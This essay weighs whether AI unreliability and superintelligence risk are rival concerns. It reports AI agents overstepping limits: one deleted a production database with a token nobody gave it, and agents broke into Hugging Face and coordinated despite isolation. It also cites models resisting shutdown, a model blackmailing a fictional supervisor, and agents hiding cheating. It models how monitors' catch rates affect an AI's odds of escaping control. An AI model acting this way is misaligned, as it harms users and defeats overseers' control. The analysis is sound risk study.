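# Unreliable AI and Superintelligence Risk: Rival or Complementary Concerns?

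## What are the two concerns, and in what ways could they conflict?

One concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI systems are unreliable, and that people and firms trust them with more than they can handle. The other is that AI systems may become so capable that people lose control of them. Some critics think the first concern refutes the second, since machines that still make elementary mistakes seem unable to overpower anyone. Others complain that talk of superintelligent machines draws attention away from the failures of machines already in use. Some researchers treat both concerns as parts of a single problem.

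Unreliable AI harmed PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. A coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during a routine task, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026), then found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to issue a deletion command. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and nothing limited what the token could do. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command removed both. The outage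 lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and some rental firms could not find bookings for customers at the counter. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

Most of the evidence for the other concern comes from laboratories. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to call up each new problem. Partway through, the experimenters told the models that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut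 the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the experimenters wrote that the instruction outranked every other.

The accounts of PocketOS do not suggest that the deletion served any goal, whereas avoiding shutdown in the experiment let the model finish its task. It is still unclear how deliberate that resistance was. Two researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down, which suggests that confusion accounted for part of the result. The PocketOS deletion was not purely a blunder either, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the job, and people who worry about control also watch for that behavior.

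### Terms

*Capability* is what a system can do at its best or on average, and evaluators usually measure it as the share of tasks the system completes. *Reliability* is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a weaker one can be highly reliable within its range. Suppose two agents each complete 90 out of 100 tasks on average. One always fails on the same ten, so its owner can learn not to assign it those. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing each time it attempts any task. Over five runs, the first agent completes the same 90 tasks every time. The second completes only about 59 of the 100 in all five runs (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and nobody can predict which ones. Both agents get the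 same score on a test that reports average success. The *capability-reliability gap* is the difference between what a system can sometimes do and what people can depend on it to do.

A system is *brittle* if it handles some inputs or conditions well but fails abruptly when they change slightly. For example, a brittle agent might manage a database competently but fail when the database returns its columns in a different order.

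*Overtrust* is the human error of relying on a system more than its record of performance justifies. A lawyer overtrusts a chatbot, for example, by filing a brief without checking the precedents it supplied, some of which do not exist. An agent can encourage overtrust when its stated confidence exceeds its success rate, because users then have a poor guide to which answers need checking.

An *AI agent* is an AI system, such as Cursor, that takes actions through software tools over many steps with little human input. A reader has a chance to notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already deleted a file by the time anyone notices its mistake. Rabanser and colleagues therefore judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

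*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess engine beats everyone at chess but does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would surpass, for example, the best chemists, programmers, generals and negotiators at their own work.

*Misalignment* occurs when a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. An observer could call this brittleness, since the agent failed in unfamiliar conditions, but the agent could still navigate the game competently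 and used that skill to reach the wrong place.

*Loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, if a system had copied itself to computers its developer could not reach, switching off the original would not stop the copies. A system can resist shutdown without humans losing control. In an experiment that Thorstad also recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to emails which implied that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. The emails and the supervisor were fictional, and the experimenters kept control throughout. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity.

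A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems, and extinction is its extreme case. PocketOS's outage was far too small to qualify. So was the damage from WannaCry, the malicious software that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, though a catastrophe might involve similar disruption on a much larger scale. The collapse of power and water supplies across a continent would qualify. The definition covers any cause, so such a collapse would be a catastrophe whether a confused agent set it off or a superintelligence planned it.

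### Three senses of rivalry

Someone who calls the two concerns rivals may mean that they conflict over facts, attention or remedies, and evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another.

The two concerns conflict on a factual point if evidence of unreliability lowers the probability of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power that people cannot win back. Agents' weakness at long tasks does lower it, because a system would probably need to carry out complicated plans over extended periods to escape human control. In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. How long this remains reassuring depends on how fast agents improve. The same review reports that the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, which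 produced that measurement, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026).

Both warnings could be true and still compete for money, talent and political time. The *International AI Safety Report* shows how hard it is to tell whether one concern is displacing another. Its 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Someone who worries mainly about biased algorithms could fairly see present harms losing ground, although the editors explain that they wanted to complement other assessments, including a United Nations panel's. But the report kept unreliability, which has its own section directly before the one on loss of control, in a chapter on malfunctions. The two concerns therefore did not compete with each other in that document,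 though together they may have displaced others. The contents of one report are weak evidence of how budgets or parliamentary time are divided.

A remedy for one risk may also reduce the other, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion illustrates the first two possibilities. Deletions through its programming interface used to take effect at once, but the company now delays them for 48 hours so that customers can undo them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The delay works well against accidents but does almost nothing about a system that copies itself elsewhere or deceives the people who monitor it. Railway is also reassessing the permissions that its access tokens carry. A token that cannot delete a database protects the database from both a confused agent and a misaligned one, and Bengio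 and colleagues count permissions among the features of a deployment that bear on loss of control.

Improving reliability could also do harm. Rabanser and colleagues caution that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals at odds with its user's intent. Greater consistency would then make it pursue the wrong goals more steadily. Conversely, Thorstad argues that existing technical methods for making agents accept shutdown carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they reduce the model's performance at its ordinary work.

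People can therefore see the two concerns as rivals in one sense and complements in another without contradicting themselves. Someone who believes that today's agents are far too erratic to seize power can still want narrow permissions for them, and so can someone who expects a takeover within the decade. But if unreliability makes a takeover unlikely, engineers who fix it remove that protection. A critic who finds unreliability reassuring but also demands that companies fix it needs another reason to expect safety once they do.

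### "Not yet", "never" and "in another way"

Critics who cite brittleness often leave it unclear whether they conclude that AI is *not yet* dangerous in the way that people who fear superintelligence describe, that it *never* will be, or that it is dangerous *in another way*, through the mistakes of weak systems in important places. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion essay, moves among all three. It says AI is unlikely to conquer humanity "anytime soon", which is a claim about timing. It also says that AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips and technicians, so in most scenarios people could stop a hostile machine by cutting the power. That would be an argument for "never" if it had no time limit. Finally, it says the most worrying systems are "incomplete intelligences" with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure, which is a claim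 about a different danger.

Different evidence bears on each. "Not yet" describes present systems, so it needs regular checking. Bengio and colleagues, for example, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they drew on evidence from before December 2025. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident the essay mentions. The break-in does not overturn their conclusion, since it falls well short of an irrecoverable loss of control, but anyone who repeats that conclusion now has newer evidence to consider.

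A claim of "never" needs much more support than a list of current failures. It needs either a limit that no future system will pass or a safeguard that will keep working against far more capable systems. Cutting the power works only if somebody notices the danger in time, has access to the switch and is willing to use it. The essay says that AI depends on humanity "at least for the foreseeable future", which weakens the claim to "not yet". Thorstad defends a weaker claim that is easily confused with "never", which is that nobody has yet given adequate grounds for thinking that an AI on course for existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. That could be true even if such an AI would in fact be hard to shut down.

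The phrase "in another way" is compatible with either of the other two positions, and also with believing that superintelligence is a serious threat, because it adds a danger without ruling out any others. The essay illustrates its incomplete intelligences with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth and everyone on it into paper clips. Bostrom's machine has a foolish goal but needs immense capability to achieve it, so the example illustrates the fear of superintelligence at least as much as the fear of unreliable software.

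### The camps

The main positions overlap, and some writers hold more than one. Reliability researchers such as Rabanser and colleagues treat erratic behaviour as a measurable engineering fault, and want agents to meet a higher standard of reliability as people give them more autonomy. Those who fear loss of control, among them Bostrom and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, think that powerful AI systems could threaten humanity's survival and that work to prevent this should start early. Sceptics of superintelligence, including the Live Science essayist, think expensive disappointment is likelier than conquest and suspect that AI companies profit from the fear. Critics of the arguments for superintelligence risk, such as Thorstad, do not predict what will happen but ask for better support for the premises. Others fear that flawed systems could do very great harm long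 before anyone builds a superintelligence. This view is associated with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who separates "AI risk" from "AGI risk", the risk from machines that match or surpass people at nearly every cognitive task.

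## Does brittleness show that fears of catastrophe are misplaced?

Critics who think so rarely write the argument out in full. With every step included, it goes like this:

1. Today's AI systems fail often and unpredictably on long or unfamiliar tasks.
2. To take control from humans, AI systems would have to carry out long chains of actions without a fatal error, while people tried to stop them.
3. This unreliability will last, or engineers will reduce it slowly and in plain view, through work that also gives people more control.
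4. So an AI takeover is not a serious concern now.

The conclusion covers takeover only, not catastrophes that unreliable systems might cause by accident.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a detailed version of this argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so their case depends less on AI staying weak than on how much power organisations give it. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute the slow adoption of newer methods largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that testers do not foresee.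 For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs during testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody would know when the hospital needed the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a system will have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paper clips. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it before anyone let it run a factory.

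Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, applies the argument to AI takeover. He considers four ways AI systems might seize power. They might become indispensable to officials and steer them, run a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught, behave well until robots could replace human supply chains, or compromise every computer on Earth at once. All four would require AI far more reliable than today's. Skorburg thinks unreliability protects people only for now, and expects the gap between capability and reliability to close eventually.

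Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most agents, will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the threat from superintelligence would have to come from some other design, and the failures of language models would be poor evidence about how that design would behave.

Some sceptics do not rely on brittleness, so refuting the argument from brittleness would not refute their reasons. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, argues that people can unplug AI, that companies now supervise it, and that models mostly do what people tell them, all of which could be true of a perfectly reliable system. Kaplan, an AI expert interviewed by Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, has argued that we may already have something like human-level general AI, yet he puts extinction by AI in the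 same category as an alien invasion.

### Where today's agents fail

There is good evidence that agents fail often. Skorburg cites a benchmark of realistic office projects on which the leading model met every requirement in only 3% of tasks. On a test of real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt, but right five times in a row only 29% of the time. Independent errors would produce almost the same drop, since 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.29. If both figures describe the same model, its mistakes were spread more or less randomly across the test rather than concentrated in a few hard problems.

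Businesses have adjusted to this. Pan and colleagues interviewed and surveyed over a hundred people who build agents. Of the agents in use that they could measure, 68% take at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and nearly half take fewer than five. Skorburg, who also cites the study, says teams deliberately give up autonomy to get reliability. The figures therefore show how many steps companies let agents take on their own, which may be far fewer than the agents could take.

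Averages also hide large differences between fields. Skorburg grants that AI is quickly becoming superhuman where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and coding, while progress in social and organisational settings is much slower. Much of hacking is also easy to check, because an intruder finds out at once whether a stolen password works. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found ways to communicate and coordinate.

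In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the break-in and admit that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) covers three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one, a Claude agent went beyond computer code and used social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access.

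Agents often fail, but they are comparatively good at breaking into servers, a skill that an escaping system would need. A takeover would require much more, such as winning over officials and keeping power stations running, and most of Skorburg's evidence concerns open-ended work of that sort.

### The arithmetic of a long plan

The claim that brittle machines cannot take over rests on the intuition that even a system that rarely makes mistakes would almost always fail at a long enough plan. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plan has 500 steps, an AI system completes each step with 99% probability, and any error ends the attempt. The chance of completing the whole plan is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66%.

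Now suppose the system can make 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9%.

Skorburg makes a related point, that headline benchmark scores can make a model look better than it is. If a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time and gets four tries, its score is 99.8% if any success counts, 80% if testers score single attempts, and 41% if all four must succeed. The right way to count depends on the job. An accountant has to get every tax return right, so the strictest score is the relevant one. If failed attempts have no consequences for a system trying to escape, it needs to succeed only once, so the most lenient score applies.

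Failures usually do cost something, because people may notice them. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that people catch a failed attempt and end the whole effort. The system can succeed at once, with probability *s*. Or it can fail unnoticed, with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*), which puts it back where it started. Its chance *P* of succeeding eventually, however many tries it takes, therefore satisfies

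P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P, which gives P = s / (s + (1 − s)d).

With *s* at 0.66% and *d* at 10%, *P* is about 6%, because the first success would take about 152 attempts on average, while people would catch the system after about ten failures. Unreliability protects people here mainly because they notice the failures. If they caught only one failure in a hundred, the same system would succeed about 40% of the time.

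| Success per step | A single attempt succeeds | Eventual success if people catch 50% of failures | If they catch 10% | If they catch 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.66% | 1.3% | 6% | 40% |
| 99.5% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 75% | 94% | 99% |

The protection that brittleness provides also disappears quickly as the system improves. At 99.9% reliability per step, a single attempt succeeds 61% of the time, so even people who caught every failure would usually be too late. They would have to stop attempts that were going well, which is much harder than responding to a visible blunder.

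Real agents would differ from this model in several ways. Most importantly, they can correct their own errors. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes makes a fatal error on only 0.1% of steps, which puts it in the table's bottom row. Saving progress helps almost as much. If the 500 steps are split into ten stages of 50 and the system repeats only the stage it failed, its chance of finishing rises from 6% to about 53%, with people still catching 10% of failures. Agents that communicate through message boards, as those in the Hugging Face break-in did, can also pass on a partial success to copies that have not got that far.

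Copies of one model may also all fail for the same reason, because they have the same blind spots. If there is a 50% chance that the plan contains a flaw that no copy can get past, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 50%. But shared blind spots can hurt the defenders too. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using language models to judge whether an agent's proposed actions are safe, and a judge built on the same model as the agent might miss the agent's mistakes.

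The formula also assumes that attempts come one at a time and that people can respond between them. If 1,000 copies start together and finish before anyone reacts, the chance of at least one success returns to 99.9%. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, list large numbers as one source of power for AI, because copying software is cheap and many cooperating systems could achieve what none could alone.

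Opposition makes brittleness a greater handicap for an AI. Defenders who notice a failed attempt can repair the weakness it exposed, so the next attempt is harder. Gyges argues that an AI that can find a software flaw to exploit can also find it for someone who wants to fix it. Some steps also allow no second try. A hacking program can guess at a password for days, but an AI that tries to blackmail a minister and fails has probably alerted the government. The argument from brittleness is therefore stronger for plans that depend on deceiving people over a long period than for plans that run mostly inside computers.

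Bales and colleagues point out that people might also hand power to AI voluntarily because it does useful work, as when a military gives it control of drones. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites Dead Hand, a Soviet system that people built and authorised, which would have launched nuclear weapons automatically if the country's leaders were killed. An AI that acquired power this way would not have to carry out 500 hostile steps, although it would still have to keep the power once people wanted it back.

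### Who notices the failures?

Gyges's case depends on people noticing problems. Gyges writes that airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants basically work as long as somebody is watching them, and that most AI companies now watch their agents because one big incident in July frightened them. Gyges adds that there have been no big incidents since. On this view, *d* is high and rising.

The July incident is awkward evidence for that because, according to Singal, OpenAI did not notice the break-in until Hugging Face told it. A less alert victim might not have raised the alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor report that details of many other cases emerged later. In one, agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and in another they attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Nobody can work out *d* from a list of known incidents, because the list omits failures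 that nobody caught.

Narayanan and Kapoor still find the incidents somewhat reassuring, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. One would expect this if dangerous behaviour grows gradually and can be seen early. But being bad at hiding is a kind of unreliability. If agents become more dependable at everything else, they may well get better at covering their tracks too, and then *s* would rise while *d* fell.

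There are already some signs that AI systems can hide their misbehaviour. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents it discusses acted of their own volition, but grants that they covered up cheating. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano helped to invent one of the standard methods for training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. If he is right, training removes visible failures but leaves some hidden ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point to defenders' advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception. It is still unknown how much those advantages would help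 against a much more capable model.

Noticing a failure helps only if someone then ends the effort. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira debated this with Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who expects smaller disasters to give people plenty of chances to learn and respond. Shapira objected that he could not see anyone with a button that stops every AI company's systems. Korman answered that outsiders could step in and that, in the extreme, a president could bomb the data centre. This assumes that the government would find out in time and that the system would still be in one place. The record since July is mixed. OpenAI announced that it would withhold its latest model because of safety concerns, the kind of response Korman expects. But Narayanan and Kapoor say it is still unclear whether public anger will change how companies behave.

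### Does reliability arrive slowly, with control attached?

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best example of how this could go well. The company spent more than a decade on the technology and started with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads follow a grid and the weather is predictable. Skorburg reports that by June 2026 its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar lesson from self-driving cars in general. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but cars needed over two decades of a similar cycle of practice and improvement because safety limited how much driving each version could do.

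Skorburg, however, argues that companies released today's agents with far more capability than reliability, roughly the opposite of what Waymo did. PocketOS did not have to wait for a decade of test results before giving a coding agent access to its systems. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations, by their nature, require evidence that a system is reliable before they give it access to anything important. The claim fits hospitals and airlines, where regulators can punish carelessness, better than it fits small software companies. The New Lines Institute (2026) likewise expects unreliability to keep limiting machine learning in safety-critical work.

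Even a strict rule about adoption would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also left military AI out of their original essay, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. This is a large omission because armed forces are among the organisations most able to give an AI system dangerous power.

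Slow adoption is also weak evidence about what AI could do if nobody were holding it back. In Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, Nathan Witkin notes how little AI has affected the economy and argues that a mixture of brilliant and terrible performance does not make a "machine God". But he also gives a more ordinary explanation, that companies find it slow and messy to redesign their work around a new technology. A system that had escaped its developers would not face that delay.

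Gradual improvement in the reliability of each step can produce fast improvement on long plans. In the table, raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate of a single attempt at a 500-step plan from under 1% to 61%. Engineers who tracked individual steps would see steady progress, while anyone who tracked 500-step plans would see repeated failure and then, fairly quickly, regular success. People who waited for long plans to work before taking the risk seriously might get little warning.

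Nielsen accepts that responding to problems as they arise has worked for thousands of innovations, but he argues that it works only if capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. One expert's mistake can't settle whether fears of catastrophe are misplaced, since other experts have wrongly predicted technologies that never arrived. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research, and thinks this could soon produce billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. Narayanan and Kapoor think a gradual increase in automation is more likely, partly because AI developers already rely heavily on AI. If Christiano is right about the speed, the claim that reliability will come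 slowly is wrong.

Even if AI slowly becomes reliable, people might still be unable to control it. One of Skorburg's four scenarios requires an AI to behave well for a long time and then turn on people once robots no longer need them. The first part of that plan is dependable work, which developers are trying hard to produce for commercial reasons. The Live Science essayist suggests that a real superintelligence would understand that it depends on human industry and so take care not to destroy it. A system that reasoned this way would also have a motive to wait until it no longer needed that industry before turning on people. Developers can catch a robot that steals paper clips by testing it on minor tasks, but they learn much less from such tests about a system that behaves well because it is being tested.

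Gyges expects misunderstandings to decline instead, because smarter models get better at working out what people want. That seems right, and that improvement would have helped with the robot. But a model can work out what someone wants without acting on it. It could correctly infer that its developer did not want it to cheat, and still cheat because cheating had earned high scores in training.

### Claims about systems that nobody has built

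People who fear superintelligence can reply that they were never talking about today's systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, state the condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nielsen explicitly assumes that superintelligence exists and sets ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aside. He says it may be decades away, but that this would not change the basic worry. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini describes the risk of doom as further along the same spectrum as other AI risks, involving models smarter than the ones he has in mind.

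The reply is logically correct. Today's agents cannot do a tax return five times in a row, which is some evidence of when anyone might build a superintelligence but almost no evidence of what it would do. Brittleness therefore supports "not yet", which is all Skorburg claims. That is still very useful to a government deciding what to do this year, since it may leave time to prepare.

Sceptics answer that a claim is weak if no present evidence can count against it. This objection applies most strongly to anyone who counts a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that AI company employees' extinction estimates are guesses about the result of years of future development, and that adding a percentage does not turn them into mathematics. The Breakthrough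 Journal's writers want to see the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers.

It applies less well to everyone else in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in the sense that further research could settle the question. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either zero or one, and further measurements showed which. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind the fear are true of real systems. On that view the claim is testable, though nobody has finished testing it. Nielsen agrees that the evidence is immature. He says the field still uses toy models, as climate science did when Svante Arrhenius and his critics disagreed about carbon dioxide, and that people differ over how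 much evidence they need before they worry.

Both sides should also treat evidence consistently. Christiano argues that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. If current behaviour can support fears of catastrophe, current failures must also count against them, at least for systems built in the same way. Christiano can meet this standard better than most because he makes claims about the near future. He thinks a swarm of AI models might try to overthrow a government, and might succeed, as early as 2027. He calls this a risk, so he would not be refuted if 2027 passed without an attempt, but his forecast of much faster progress within a year or two could clearly turn out false.

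Sceptics who say "not yet" should likewise say what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor did so on persuasion, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. An experiment showing that AI was much better than professional fundraisers at raising real donations would not refute this prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor have already discounted a test that used a £20 donation partly on that ground. An experiment in which the person being persuaded stood to lose more would be a fairer test. Developers could test the other half of the argument by having agents attempt forbidden actions under controlled conditions and recording what share of failed attempts their monitors catch. If that share fell as the agents improved, brittleness would provide much less of the protection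 that sceptics attribute to it.

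## Do AI systems become more reliable as they become more capable?

A system that never made a mistake would be perfectly reliable, so AI systems must become reliable at the limit of capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but note that today's agents are far from that limit and that researchers keep designing harder tests. The argument from brittleness depends on what happens before systems reach the limit. Its third premise is that unreliability will last, or that engineers will reduce it slowly and visibly.

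### Fifteen models, twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They took four parts of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. By safety, they mean that an agent does limited harm when it fails. They divided the four parts into twelve metrics. Consistency, for example, covers whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time and whether it takes the same kinds of action, in the same order and at a similar cost.

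The agents attempted two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the agents had to handle bookings and refunds for an airline. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

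Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They introduced faults into about 20% of the agents' calls to software tools and changed details such as date formats. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and had a language model search the records for violations, such as wrong refunds and skipped identity checks.

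An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. Two agents that are both 90% accurate can score very differently. Suppose agent A succeeds in nine out of ten runs on every task. Each task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, so A's average is 0.64. Agent B always succeeds on nine of ten tasks and always fails on the tenth, so every task scores 1 and B's average is 1.

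An agent that fails consistently scores well under this formula, and the score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent with accuracy *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)², so agent A has the lowest possible score at 90% accuracy. Some improvement in consistency therefore follows automatically when accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, even if the remaining errors are as scattered as possible.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

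| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Compliance with constraints | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability (excludes safety) | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Compliance came closest to perfect. The weaker agent broke at least one rule in a third of its tasks, while the stronger one did so in about 1%. Most violations did little harm, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind. Even a rare serious violation can be expensive.

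Calibration improved even more, though from a lower starting point. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Recent Claude models did particularly well, although almost every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench.

Discrimination did not improve to match. It is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed, so random confidence would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, tied for the lowest of the 15. Such an agent's confidence can match its overall success rate and still give its user almost no help in identifying its wrong answers.

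Consistency is the hardest result to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues find that it remains low and that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The published scores are somewhat more favorable to the newest agents. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency, while the ten in the middle scored between 0.55 and 0.73. Part of that difference comes from the formula, and the least accurate agent scored 0.80 mainly because it failed repeatedly.

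Nearly all the agents coped well with broken tools. Rewording the task caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search. In τ-bench, an agent has only a few sensible ways to respond to a request to change a flight, which limits the damage a misreading can cause.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. How small the gains look depends partly on the scale. An agent that is wrong five times out of six still scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves little room for improvement. Measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, reliability still lags accuracy, but by much less. Between the two agents in the table, that shortfall halves for reliability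 and falls by three quarters for accuracy. The overall score leaves out safety, which improved noticeably, because averaging it in could have hidden a rare disaster.

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work that agents do. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single type of agent software. The language model that judged violations may have made mistakes. Where they could, the researchers also set the models to minimize variation in their output, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

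The measurements also had to be corrected. The original formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so a task that an agent completed four times out of five scored the same as one it completed about half the time. The team also found that agents could access GAIA's answers, sometimes directly from a copy on the web, and blocked that access before publishing the final results.

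### Success on longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, has found much faster progress by measuring the length of the tasks that agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, attributes the increase in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If that is right, reliability has been improving quickly, at least on software tasks.

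METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times professionals as they complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and likewise for the 80% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, because the horizon describes how hard the task is for people.

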